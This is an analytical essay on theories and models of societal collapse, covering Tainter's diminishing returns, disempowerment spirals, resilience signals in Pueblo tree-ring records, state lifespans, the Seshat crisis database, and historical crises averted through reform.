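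The western government had some of the same means. Constantine had offered discharged soldiers vacant land, seed and 25,000 small coins called folles if they became farmers, and only 100 folles if they did anything else. In 476 the barbarian troops in Italy, whom the government could not pay, asked for land there instead. The government refused, and they mutinied and deposed the emperor. Agreeing might not have saved a state that had already lost nearly all its provinces. Settling soldiers on land would have had a better chance a century earlier, when there was still an army and a great deal of empty land.

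### A model that keeps appointing administrators

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned Tainter's argument into a computer simulation. Their simulated society has 400 units, which they think of as something like family lines. Each pair has a 2 percent chance of being linked, so a typical unit has about eight links. All the units start as labourers, and some later become administrators, who produce nothing themselves but make the labourers linked to them more productive.

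In slightly changed notation, the society's energy output is

*E* = *R* × (*U*^0.75 + *c* × *S*^0.75)

where *U* is the number of unsupervised labourers and *S* the number supervised by at least one administrator. The factor *c* measures how much supervision helps, and its standard value is 1.05. *R* is the available resource, which a random shock reduces at every step, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot. The average loss is about 6 percent.

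The society needs one unit of energy per member. Whenever it produces less, it appoints one more administrator, choosing the supervised labourer with the most links. In the basic version, administrators never become labourers again.

With no shock and no administrators, 400 labourers produce exactly what they need. The society has no reserve at the start, so even the smallest shock leads it to appoint its first administrator. The early administrators raise output, which peaks at about 15 percent above need with about 22 administrators, according to the averaged equations that Schunck and colleagues derive. Even then, a shock large enough to cause a shortfall occurs about once in eight steps, and each one permanently adds an administrator. Beyond about 80 administrators, the society falls short even without a shock, so it appoints another at every step until no labourers are left.

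Good administration explains less of the early boom than it seems to. The equation applies diminishing returns to each group of labourers separately, so two groups of 200 produce 19 percent more than one group of 400, even if supervision has no effect on productivity. Supervising all 400, with none lost to administration, would raise output by only 5 percent. Part of the later decline therefore comes from nearly everyone ending up in the same group, an effect with no obvious counterpart in Tainter's theory.

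Schunck and colleagues found two ways to escape. The first is higher productivity. If supervision triples output (*c* = 3), a society with 20 administrators produces nearly twice what it needs. Only a shock that destroys about half the resource can force it to appoint another. Under the model's equations, such a shock occurs about once in 27,000 steps, and the simulations ran for at most 10,000.

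The second way to avoid collapse is for members to move between roles. Schunck and colleagues let every member switch role at random, with a small probability at each step. Once this probability is above 1 in 400, so that more than one member switches per step on average, collapse becomes unlikely. With a probability of 1 in 50, however, just over half the members were administrators, because random switching pushes the two roles towards equal numbers, and the society produced only about half the energy it needed. Schunck and colleagues count this as survival because they define collapse as producing nothing at all, but in a real society it would be a famine. Sending administrators back to work after good years would presumably do better than switching at random, but they did not test this.

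They accept that collapse is "hardwired" into the basic version, because administrators can never return to labour. They defend this by noting that Tainter found few societies that had simplified themselves to solve a problem. They also discuss a model by Guzmán and colleagues, in which the available food limits the size of a warrior class and complex societies become less likely to collapse. The results depend mostly on whether a society can stop supporting people it lacks the resources to support, and the evidence for that has to come from history. Rome's rulers sometimes made cuts, and Byzantium's made large ones.

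### Resource depletion and the Mesopotamian record

A society could follow Tainter's curve for a different reason. In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) built a model with four stocks: natural resources, the economy, the bureaucracy and pollution. The economy uses up resources, the bureaucracy draws on the economy, and everything ends up as pollution. Production depends on the amount of resource left and the size of the economy, and the bureaucracy increases it somewhat. In the main version, the resource does not renew itself.

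The economy grows while the resource is plentiful and shrinks when it runs low, and the bureaucracy follows the same pattern with a delay. A graph of production against bureaucracy therefore looks much like Tainter's curve, with production rising at first and then falling while the bureaucracy is still growing. Bardi and colleagues present this as support for Tainter, but it can equally well be read as a reason for caution about his evidence. If a society that is simply running out of silver or soil produces the same curve, the curve does not show that complexity was to blame.

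*Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* finds a similar pattern in the American whaling industry between 1820 and 1880, when the fleet kept growing after its catch of sperm oil had begun to fall. The whalers' trouble came from killing too many whales, not from too many layers of government. The published version (2019) redefines complexity as the size of the whole economy instead of the bureaucracy, which takes the model even further from what Tainter meant.

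The two explanations call for different remedies. If complexity is the problem, cutting the bureaucracy should help. In the depletion model, halving the bureaucracy during the decline does not restore the earlier prosperity, because the resource is gone. Bardi and colleagues criticise Tainter for omitting the exhaustion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain from his 1988 book. Roman metal production fell sharply in the third century, but they admit that this does not prove the mines were running out. War and plague could also have stopped the work. And most of Rome's revenue came from farmland, which, unlike a mine, can recover.

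Ancient Mesopotamia offers a better chance to test the theory, because its cities came together in a large state and broke apart again five or six times. Thompson (2004), in *Complexity, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Serial Mesopotamian Fragmentation*, compared 11 variables from 3400 to 1000 BC, including river levels, dry periods, attacks from outside, trade collapses, changes of regime and the size of empires. He found fairly strong support for a link between diminishing returns and fragmentation, but both were less closely connected with the recurring political and economic crises than he had expected. A worsening climate was associated with the crises, fragmentation and falling population.

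No figures for returns exist, so Thompson used the size and growth of the urban population instead. But cities tend to shrink when a state breaks up, whatever the cause, so this measure was almost certain to show some connection with collapse. The link with climate is at least as interesting, because Tainter argues that a drought can explain a collapse only if something had already weakened the society. Specialists have also argued that Mesopotamian cities were used to governing themselves and went back to it whenever they could. If they are right, the occasional empires need more explanation than their collapses do.

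### When collapse may be the sensible choice

Tainter concludes that a society that collapses may not have failed to adapt. If complexity costs more than it brings in, losing some of it saves money, and collapse "may be the most appropriate response". Some Romans seem to have preferred the barbarians to the empire. In 378 some miners in the Balkans went over to the Visigoths, and writers of the next century described people who hoped the barbarians would free them from their taxes. The kingdoms that replaced the western empire defended themselves against later invaders at lower cost. North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals, then declined when the eastern emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

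In the numerical example, the society at *C* = 400 has no surplus, so it would gain from almost any reduction. The society at 225 has to be more careful, because its surplus of 375 is the same as that of a society at 25. It will be better off if it shrinks to somewhere between the two, but worse off if it falls below 25. A government that plans its cuts might aim for 100, but in a collapse nobody controls how far the society shrinks.

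Living standards fell sharply in parts of the western empire. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), describes how good pottery, tiled roofs and coins, which ordinary people had once owned, became scarce across much of the West. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel. The children of many peasants who had welcomed lower taxes may have been poorer than their parents. The Maya are an even harder case for Tainter, because their region lost much of its population. He answers that it is uncertain whether this loss happened at the same time as the political collapse, and that a choice can be sensible in the short run and turn out badly later.

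It is also misleading to call collapse a society's choice, because a peasant who stops paying taxes is deciding only for one farm. Thousands of such decisions can each be sensible and still destroy an army that all the peasants needed. The people who gain from the end of a state are often not the ones who lose by it, so whether collapse is "appropriate" depends on whose losses one counts.

Even if collapse was the western empire's best remaining option by the fifth century, that does not excuse the earlier decisions that had removed better ones. One was to keep taxing land that nobody farmed. The government could have taxed only working farms, though this would have required honest surveys. Lower taxes were also possible, since Valens stopped the increases in the East and later reduced rates somewhat. In the West, rates stayed too high for many farmers to pay.

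## Losing the ability to respond

Each time the western Roman Empire lost a province to invaders, its government had less money for the army that might have won the province back. A flood that ruins one harvest in a rich kingdom is different, because the government can repair the dikes as well after the flood as before it. The difference is partly one of degree, since any serious loss leaves a society with less to spend. But a threat that also weakens a society's ability to stop it can keep growing even when everyone knows about it and wants to stop it.

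### How a disempowerment spiral works

In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) describe a feedback loop in which a threat weakens someone's ability to respond to it, and so grows. They developed the idea to analyze disasters that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, but most of their examples are familiar. HIV, for instance, destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it, and cults separate their members from the people who might help them leave.

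One framework divides response capacity into three abilities. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do, coordination capacity is the ability to act together, and implementation capacity is the ability to carry out a decision.

The main example is a city that organised crime gradually takes over. The gang intimidates witnesses, corrupts officers and builds a reputation that keeps its opponents quiet, so it doesn't have to beat the police in open battle. Once witnesses stop talking, investigators know less about what the gang is doing. Frightened residents will not organise against it, and corrupt officers will not make arrests even when they have the evidence. The city also becomes worse at dealing with other problems, because a corrupt police force is bad at solving any crime.

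At some point the city can no longer recover by itself. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt call this point a critical threshold and argue that it typically comes well before the visible end. Some made-up numbers show why. Let the gang's strength, *T*, run from 0 to 100, and let the city's capacity be whatever is left, 100 − *T*. The gang grows by a fifth each year if nobody opposes it, and a city that does all it can reduces the gang by a tenth of the city's own capacity. The yearly change in the gang's strength is then

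0.2*T* − 0.1 × (100 − *T*) = 0.3*T* − 10,

which is zero when *T* is about 33. Above that level the gang keeps growing despite the city's best efforts, although the city still has two-thirds of its capacity. If the gang did not weaken the city's capacity at all, the threshold would be 50.

Residents would have trouble noticing that the city had passed the threshold. A gang that starts at a strength of 35 takes five years to reach 40, but only another nine to control nearly everything. Early delay is therefore dangerous. If the city ignores a gang of strength 10 for six years, the gang grows to 30 and the city can still defeat it. After seven years the gang is at 36, and the city can no longer defeat it.

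A spiral may not run to its end, because visible damage often rouses people to respond. The Netherlands spent billions on flood barriers after the 1953 flood, and governments tightened airport security within months of the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the example, if an alarmed city doubled its effort, the threshold would rise from 33 to 50, and a gang that had seemed certain to win at 40 would lose.

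But those were sudden shocks, and some slow-moving threats hide the damage they do. When witnesses are too frightened to report crimes, recorded crime may fall, and an honest mayor could take this for progress. The objection is therefore stronger for threats that use up money or soldiers than for those that keep people from learning or talking about what is happening.

Outside help can also reverse a spiral. VoxDev summarises work by Fenizia and Saggio (2024) on Italian towns where the national government dismissed city councils to remove the mafia's influence. Employment, the number of new firms and property prices all rose afterwards. An empire usually has no higher government to dismiss its corrupt officials.

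A society can sometimes escape the spiral without outside help by finding a cheaper way to respond, as Byzantium did. The idea of a spiral is also easy to overuse in hindsight, since every society that fell had by definition lost the ability to prevent its fall. To show that a spiral caused the fall, historians need evidence that the society was weakening beforehand.

### Slower recovery as a sign of weakness

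A society's resilience is its ability to recover from a shock and keep its main functions. Resilience can decline while everything still seems to work, but slower recovery from small shocks may reveal the decline. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down and look for it in lakes, climates and human bodies as well as societies.

If half of a disturbance persists from each year to the next, a shock of 100 has shrunk to 12.5 after three years. If 90 percent persists, 73 remains after three years, and the shock takes 22 years to fall below 10. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded. When a share *φ* of each disturbance persists and the yearly shocks have variance *σ*², the variance of the resulting fluctuations is

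*σ*²/(1 − *φ*²).

The variance is 1.33*σ*² when half of a disturbance persists into the next year and 5.26*σ*² when 90 percent does, which is about four times as large although the shocks are no worse. Each year also resembles the year before it more closely. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation, and here it equals *φ*. Someone with a long enough record could look for rising variance and autocorrelation without knowing what the shocks had been.

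Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, use a small model of public attitudes to show how a society might slow down in this way:

*A*ₜ = tanh(*P* + *cA*ₜ₋₁ + *σξ*ₜ)

*A* is the average attitude, which runs from −1 when everyone is content to +1 when everyone wants change. *P* measures how serious people think their problems are, and *c* measures the pressure to agree with others. The last term stands for random shocks such as bad harvests, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

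With *c* set to 2 and *P* at 0, the average attitude settles at −0.96, and only 17 percent of a small disturbance persists into the next year. When *P* rises to 0.5, the average rises only to −0.80, so most people still seem content, but 71 percent of a disturbance now persists. A much smaller shock can also turn people against the existing order, because it has to push the average only above about −0.6, rather than above 0 as it does when *P* is 0. When *P* passes 0.53, the contented state disappears and the average jumps to nearly +1 without any shock.

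### What the Pueblo timbers show

Scheffer and colleagues looked for these signs among the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest. Archaeologists have been collecting building timbers there for a century. If a timber still has its outermost ring, that ring gives the year the tree was felled. The number of trees felled each year provides a record of construction from about AD 500 to 1300 that is far more exact than most evidence about ancient societies.

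Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) dates four of the record's five transformations to around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. The other began in 1217 with a sharp drop in tree felling. During most of these transformations, people changed where they lived, how they built and what kind of pottery they made.

For each period of growing construction, Scheffer and colleagues removed the long-term trend and calculated the autocorrelation of what was left in a moving window, usually 60 years long. The autocorrelation rose before every transformation except the last. They then compared each period with 1,000 randomised series that had the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations, and combined the results. The probability of such a consistent rise by chance was 0.0038. This combined result may be stronger than the result for any single period, because five independent periods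 would together give about 0.004 even if chance alone could produce each rise 7.5 percent of the time.

It is less certain that tree felling measures social stability. In a university news release that the Santa Fe Institute adapted, Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, said the record was "like a social thermometer", because construction was vital to these societies and any departure from normal meant something was going on. The paper more cautiously states that felling is not a straightforward measure of people's attitudes, but argues that insecurity and unrest would have affected how much they built.

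The analysis also has a statistical problem. It covers periods when construction was growing, so the later years have more timbers to count. Small counts are noisy, and the noise hides autocorrelation. Suppose a society's building activity always varies by 20 percent, and half of each disturbance persists into the next year. If archaeologists find about 5 timbers for each year early in a period, they will measure an autocorrelation of only 0.08. With 50 timbers a year later on, they will measure 0.33, although the society's resilience has not changed. The variance of the counts will also rise. The randomised series do not correct for this, because their noise stays roughly constant throughout.

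Growing counts might therefore explain part of the result. But besides the timbers, the study's conclusion also rests on an earlier study led by Kohler, which found that violence increased towards the end of three of the main periods. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that villages outgrew their nearby fields and wood supplies while inequality rose. They think the changes were probably overdue, because sunk costs would have kept people attached to their villages and rituals.

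Drought alone does not explain why these periods ended. Scheffer and colleagues measured growing conditions by estimating how much of the region was suitable for maize without irrigation, averaged over the current year and the previous five. People built more when conditions had been good. But bad spells occurred in every period without ending it, and those around 700 and 890 were milder than some that the farmers had already survived. Construction was already declining when drought arrived before the transformation of the mid-1100s.

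The 1200s were different. The drop in 1217 coincided with unusually poor conditions for maize, and people built very little for about a decade. Conditions then improved, but autocorrelation and variance showed no clear trend before the final crisis. Construction began to come to an end in the 1270s, during a severe downturn in the climate, and all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners area for the south and southeast.

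Scheffer and colleagues conclude that outside pressures, including the climate, must have caused this last departure, because the internal warning signs were missing. That seems too definite. The final period was so short that they had to use 20-year windows, and an autocorrelation calculated from 20 values has a standard error of about 0.2. Noise that large could easily have hidden a moderate rise, as they partly acknowledge.

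It is also unclear how useful such a signal would have been as a warning. Scheffer and colleagues identified the collapses in construction by eye and then examined the years before them. This method can show that slowing down came before most of the transformations, but not how often a society slows down and then recovers. A Pueblo leader with these statistics would have needed to know both to judge the danger.

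### Whether states become fragile with age

If societies tend to lose resilience, old states should be more likely to end than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. They used two databases of premodern states. MOROS, which Luke Kemp built, supplied 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and Seshat, a databank of historical societies, supplied 291.

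In both databases, the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off, so 200 years is not a deadline. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Scheffer told Wageningen University's magazine *Resource*, in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival.

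The apparent ageing may come from missing records. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, argues that a state that fell within a few years often left few traces, or that historians remember it as a revolt. England's republican Commonwealth, which lasted eleven years, could easily count as a revolutionary period instead of a state. The Seshat researchers also mostly sampled history at 100-year intervals, so a state that lasted 30 years had only a 30 percent chance of existing on a sampled date.

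In Wand's model, a state's real risk of ending never changes, but the state is more likely to enter the records the longer it lasts. The probability that a state of age *t* is on record is 1 − exp(−*λt*). If *λ* is 0.01, a state that lasted 20 years has an 18 percent chance of being recorded, and one that lasted 200 years has an 86 percent chance. With a true risk of 0.5 percent a year, the recorded states would seem to face an annual risk of 0.12 percent at age 20 and 0.45 percent at age 200, leveling off near 0.5 percent after that. Scheffer and colleagues found a very similar pattern.

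Wand's model fitted the MOROS data almost exactly as well as theirs and the Seshat data slightly less well, so neither dataset can be strong evidence for either explanation. He did not claim to have refuted them, and they had acknowledged that their selection was biased against areas with poor records.

Another difficulty is that *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) dates the start and end of each state by rough agreement among experts, who often do not define "start" or "end". The Byzantine Empire, for example, might have ended in 1204, when Crusaders took Constantinople, or in 1453, when the Ottomans did. The dataset also excludes governments that relied on their ruler's charisma. That is a reasonable way to define a state, but it makes young states look safer by leaving out realms that fell apart when their founder died.

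MOROS counts some changes that were not collapses as "ends", such as a new dynasty in China or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. In some of these cases, the society may have been responding to its problems. Kemp also reports an earlier study of 42 empires that found no ageing, with an empire as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

Even the levelling off is hard to interpret. If some states were fragile from the start, most of those would have ended by age 200. The average risk could then hold steady even as each surviving state grew weaker, because the survivors were sturdier to begin with. Scheffer and colleagues list several possible causes of ageing, including environmental damage, complexity, inequality and extractive institutions. Tainter and Kemp could therefore both cite the result as support, and the lifespans are not enough to tell which of them is right.

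### Populations that recovered better after many setbacks

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, found that frequent setbacks made populations better able to survive later ones. A disempowerment spiral would be expected to do the opposite, making each setback harder to survive than the last. The researchers compared 16 regions across 30,000 years and identified 154 population downturns. Because nobody counted those populations, they used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, assuming that more people leave more remains. They identified a downturn where the number of dates fell well below what steady growth would have produced.

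The researchers scored each downturn on how far activity fell and on how much of the loss the population had recovered by the end. If activity fell from 100 to 60 and then returned to 90, the population had regained three-quarters of its loss, which gave a recovery score of 0.6. The median score was 0.64, so a typical population regained slightly more than three-quarters of what it had lost. The median downturn lasted 98 years, so people alive at the start of one would usually have died before it ended.

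Populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more. The frequency of downturns accounted for 46 percent of the variation in how well populations withstood them and 29 percent in how well they recovered. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that setbacks taught people about their land, strengthened the networks they used to share knowledge and encouraged them to build useful infrastructure. Riris told the New York Times, "There tends not to be wholesale collapse" (Zimmer 2024).

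Their measure of frequency weakens the finding, because part of the link between frequent downturns and small losses may come from the calculation itself. For each downturn, they count how many the region has had so far and divide by the length of that downturn. A region's fifth downturn therefore has a frequency of 100 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years and 10 if it lasts 500, however long the gaps between downturns were. Short downturns are thus counted as more frequent, and they also have less time to become deep.

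They also left out regional studies that had found no downturns. Their results compare populations with more and fewer setbacks, so they cannot show whether populations became fragile after a very long time without any.

The finding can be true even if states weaken with age, because radiocarbon dates reflect population size rather than the strength of governments. The Mycenaeans survived the fall of their palaces, and a series of such collapses could leave farmers better prepared for trouble even as successive governments failed. But the finding does make spirals look unlikely as the usual history of whole populations.

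The idea that societies learn from setbacks is less reassuring for slow-moving threats, because people can learn from a setback only if they recognise it as one. Recurring droughts gave the Maya of the Puuc hills a reason to build cisterns. In southern Mesopotamia, salt reduced harvests by about 8 percent of their original size in a century, and farmers had much less to learn from because they never saw a clear beginning or end to the problem.

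## What comparisons across many societies show

Most explanations of collapse come from searching for mistakes in societies that fell. This can cause selection bias, because the cases were chosen for their outcome. A mistake that appears in nearly every collapse may have been just as common in societies that survived.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 societies, 100 collapsed, and 90 of those had ignored warnings. A historian who studied only the collapsed societies might conclude that ignoring warnings was the main cause. But if 600 of the 900 survivors had also ignored warnings, then only 90 of the 690 societies that ignored them collapsed, or 13 percent. The rate for all 1,000 societies was 10 percent, so knowing that a society ignored warnings raises the estimated chance that it collapsed by only three percentage points.

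Warnings were still worth heeding in this example. Only 10 of the 310 societies that acted on them collapsed, or about 3 percent, while those that ignored them collapsed four times as often. If 810 of the survivors had ignored warnings, the rate would have been 10 percent in both groups, and heeding warnings would have made no difference. The 100 collapsed societies would look the same in both cases, so studying them alone could not show whether heeding warnings helped.

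### A database of 168 crises

To reduce this bias, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues built the Crisis Database, which they describe in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (2025). The database covers 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age and is part of Seshat, the databank that also supplied data for the study of ageing states. The researchers began with about 250 cases and dropped those with too little data. They counted a period as a crisis if unrest or institutional failure seemed to be rising compared with the previous 50 years or so, whether or not a disaster followed. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the work.

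The researchers checked each case for 15 harmful outcomes, such as an epidemic, a civil war, the murder of a ruler or the loss of the capital, and for six kinds of reform. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the public version of these records, marks each outcome and reform as present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent or unknown. A crisis's severity score is the number of harmful outcomes it had.

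Hoyer (2024) reports in *History's crisis detectives* that over half of the crises led to civil war or a major uprising, about 35 percent to the assassination of a ruler, and almost 40 percent to lost territory or complete collapse. Jehn puts collapse alone at around 5 percent. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries.

The main finding is that the outcomes were uncorrelated. If half of 168 crises bring a civil war, 35 percent bring an assassination, and the two are unrelated, about 29 crises should bring both. A much larger overlap would suggest that one tends to lead to the other, or that they share a cause. In the earlier version, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) also report that a society's territory, religion, administrative size and historical period did little to predict what it would suffer, and they conclude that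 there is no typical crisis.

Poor records may explain part of this. Suppose two outcomes each occur in half of all crises and have a true correlation of 0.4, but researchers code each wrongly one time in five. The correlation in the data would be only about 0.14, slightly too small to distinguish from chance with 168 cases.

Missing evidence also distorts the severity scores. In Seshat's records, 11 of the 15 harmful outcomes are unknown for the end of the Hohokam, a farming people of what is now Arizona who abandoned their settlements after about 1350. Three harms are recorded: population decline, collapse and fragmentation. The regent Wang Mang's overthrow of China's Western Han dynasty also has three recorded harms, but none of its outcomes is unknown, and the state stayed in one piece. If unknown outcomes count as zero, the two crises get the same severity score. *Navigating polycrisis*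 (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) seems to count them this way, since its mildest group includes cases where the sources do not mention any harm. Counting unknowns as zero might also be why crises of the last thousand years look somewhat worse than older ones.

The database also leaves out decades when little went wrong, so it can show what tends to follow a crisis but not what causes one.

### Why pressure builds up

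Several of the same researchers explain the causes with structural-demographic theory. The political scientist Jack Goldstone developed it to explain revolutions, and Peter Turchin later extended it. The theory divides a society into ordinary people, elites and the state. The pressures it describes build over decades, so they are a slow-moving threat that the society itself creates.

In this theory, unrest usually begins with a growing population. When there are more workers than the land or the cities can employ, wages fall, rents rise and ordinary people become poorer, a process called popular immiseration. Landlords and employers gain from it, so more families become rich enough to want high office for their sons. The number of offices barely grows, so the number of disappointed candidates rises much faster than the number of candidates. If the candidates for 100 posts increase from 110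 to 200, the number left without a post increases from 10 to 100. Some of them then find followers among the poor. Hong Xiuquan, who repeatedly failed China's civil service examinations, went on to lead the Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864, often described as the deadliest civil war in history.

The third pressure is on the state's finances. Elites use their influence to keep their own taxes low, and the government runs short of money for soldiers and relief. A bad harvest or an assassination that the government could once have handled may then set off a revolt. Researchers combine measures of the three pressures into a Political Stress Indicator, and the theory predicts that violence becomes more likely as the indicator rises.

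The theory is hard to test because it is so flexible. Researchers have measured popular immiseration by real wages in the United States and by access to farmland elsewhere. This is reasonable, since few people in farming societies earn wages, but it lets researchers choose whichever measure fits the theory. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) also accept that nearly every society has some kind of crisis within two or three centuries, so predicting one is a useful test only if the prediction includes a date. In 2010 Turchin forecast instability around 2020, but one forecast is not much of a test. Jehn also disputes Turchin's view that societies move through long cycles of growth and breakdown, because states should then usually end in a major crisis, and the database does not show that.

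The theory also does not explain why some crises are much worse than others. Its supporters acknowledge this and wrote *Crises Averted* partly to explain the difference.

### Four crises that stayed small

The study examines four societies that came under pressure and had violent unrest but avoided a civil war or revolution at the time. In early Rome, plebeians, the citizens outside the ruling patrician families, occupied a hill near the city in 494 BC to protest against debts, rents and military service. Over the next two centuries the patricians gave them their own officials, abolished debt bondage and, in 287 BC, let their assembly make laws. Rome was at war in almost every decade and needed plebeian soldiers, and conquered land provided farms for some of the poor. The settlement lasted over a century, until senators killed the reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC. A hundred years of civil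 violence followed.

In Russia, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs against the wishes of many nobles, but had to make the former serfs pay for their freedom. Many ended up with less or poorer land than before. Unrest died down after the early 1860s, but revolutionaries killed Alexander in 1881 and others overthrew the monarchy in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues admit that this crisis was arguably just delayed.

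The American case is usually called the Progressive Era. The study's abstract wrongly places it in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and its main text dates the crisis to 1914–1939, although historians usually end the era in 1914. After decades of violent strikes, some industrialists began to support concessions. John D. Rockefeller Jr., for instance, let his workers elect representatives after a small war between miners and the authorities in Colorado. Unrest fell sharply after the First World War, and the government extended workers' rights further in the 1930s. The crisis also eased partly because Congress restricted immigration in 1924 and leading universities tightened admissions, largely along class and ethnic lines, which reduced competition for elite positions.

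Complexity Science Hub's *When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable* credits these outcomes to elites who accepted some losses, reforms that dealt with several grievances together, and states that could keep the reforms going. But the researchers chose the four cases because they ended mildly, which is selection bias again, this time in favour of success. To know whether reform prevents disaster, they would also need to count the societies that reformed and had a disaster anyway. The full database gives little evidence that it does, since Jehn reports no correlation between the severity of a crisis and the amount of reform. Reform could still help if governments also reform more when things are going badly, because the two effects would then cancel out.

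The cases also fit the theory less well than Hoyer and colleagues claim. They conclude that all three pressures were growing in all four societies, but they report little sign of fiscal distress in Rome, call it a minor factor in England, and describe the Russian nobility as fairly united.

### How England avoided a revolution

England is the best documented of the four cases, and historians generally agree that it came closer to revolution in the early nineteenth century than at any time since the seventeenth. The population was growing fast, and people moved to industrial cities where they worked long hours in dangerous jobs and lived in crowded, unhealthy housing. Wages had been falling since about 1750, though they rose again during the crisis. University enrolments had climbed steeply, a sign that more educated men were competing for positions.

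It is less clear how strained the state's finances were. *Crises Averted* treats the pressure as minor, but *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) describes the national debt as skyrocketing. Much of that debt came from the wars against France, and the government had little difficulty borrowing or collecting taxes, so it could afford to respond.

Britain had plenty of warning. In 1819 a huge crowd gathered in Manchester to demand the vote, and cavalry charged it, killing more than a dozen people in what became known as Peterloo. Parliament first responded by restricting public meetings. Protesters also opposed the Corn Laws, tariffs on imported grain that kept bread expensive and benefited landowners.

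By 1831 some of the elite were arguing for concessions as self-defence. The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay told the House of Commons, "Reform, that you may preserve." The House of Lords rejected the government's reform bill that October, and rioters burned parts of Bristol. The Lords gave way only in 1832, after the king agreed to create enough new members to outvote them. The Reform Act gave the vote to many middle-class men but not to most workers. This concession took little from the elite, because it separated the workers from their most influential allies.

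Two years later Parliament changed the system of poor relief, mainly to cut spending. The new Poor Law was meant to make able-bodied people enter harsh workhouses if they wanted help, though *Crises Averted* presents it as an attempt to increase support for people who could not find work. Anger at the law helped produce the People's Charter of 1838, which demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot and four other changes to Parliament. Its supporters, the Chartists, presented three large petitions between 1839 and 1848. Parliament rejected all three, and the government imprisoned many of the leaders. Soldiers killed about 20 Chartists at Newport in Wales in 1839.

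The elite did make a costly concession in 1846, when Prime Minister Robert Peel, who led the landowners' own party, repealed the Corn Laws. Manufacturers had campaigned for repeal for years, and the famine in Ireland made a tax on imported food very hard to defend. Repeal split Peel's party and ended his government. The following year, Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours.

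The Chartists had to wait much longer for the vote. *Crises Averted* states that all male citizens received it in 1867, but that year's law covered mainly householders and some lodgers in the towns. Almost all men gained the vote only in 1918, and women gained it on equal terms in 1928. The researchers also date the crisis differently in their two studies. The 2025 study ends it in 1838, before the general strike of 1842 and the unrest of 1848, while the 2023 study dates the Chartist period from 1838 to 1857.

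People with no say in the reforms bore much of the burden. Millions emigrated, which eased competition for work at home, and many settled on land taken from indigenous peoples in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Emigration can't have been decisive, though, because Ireland lost a larger share of its people and had more political violence. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

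Hoyer and colleagues praise the elites in their four cases for "future thinking", which means recognising a crisis early and giving up some privileges to prevent it. Macaulay fits this description fairly well, but most of the Lords do not. They gave way after years of protest, when a refusal had led to riots. The Roman patricians also acted after a protest, when the plebeians had walked out. In both countries, people whose lives had slowly got worse protested in ways that their rulers could not ignore.

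It is also impossible to prove that the reforms prevented a revolution, because there might not have been one anyway. Failures are easier to study because there is a disaster to investigate. The contrast with less flexible rulers can also be misleading. According to the 2026 summary, the Mamluk rulers of Egypt responded to plague and floods in the fourteenth century by building monuments instead of helping their people, and civil war, the murder of the sultan and the fall of the empire soon followed. But the sultan, An-Nasir Faraj, was murdered in 1412, and the Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

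### Similar shocks with different results

Comparing the effects of similar shocks at different times or places is a better way to learn how much a society's response matters. *Navigating polycrisis* makes this comparison for Qing China, which had serious droughts and famines in both halves of the dynasty. In the eighteenth century, state granaries distributed grain to people in need, and there was little unrest. By the nineteenth century, corruption and neglect had weakened the granaries, farmland was scarce, and thousands of educated men could not find posts. Similar natural disasters now came with far more violence. Comparing two periods of the same dynasty removes many other differences, but not all of them, since Britain also attacked China in the nineteenth century.

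In the 1590s the Ottoman Empire had what one historian calls the region's longest drought in six centuries. Revolts broke out in Anatolia while the empire was also fighting foreign wars. Hoyer and colleagues credit its survival to irrigation, water supplies, a system for distributing food, and a government strong enough to put down the revolts. But parts of the empire lost half their population or more between the 1580s and the 1630s, so the state's survival was hardly a success for its people. The losses also left fewer people to feed. Koçi Bey sent the sultan his warning at the end of this period, after real disasters, though the empire was not about to fall.

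Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, was the leading settlement in its valley for over a thousand years. Early on, it had many public buildings and no obvious palaces, and the houses of rich and poor were fairly similar in size. After about AD 800, elite houses grew larger, images of individual rulers became more common and people began to leave. Hoyer and colleagues think that growing inequality drove them away. The usual explanation is drought, but some of those who left moved to even drier parts of the valley.

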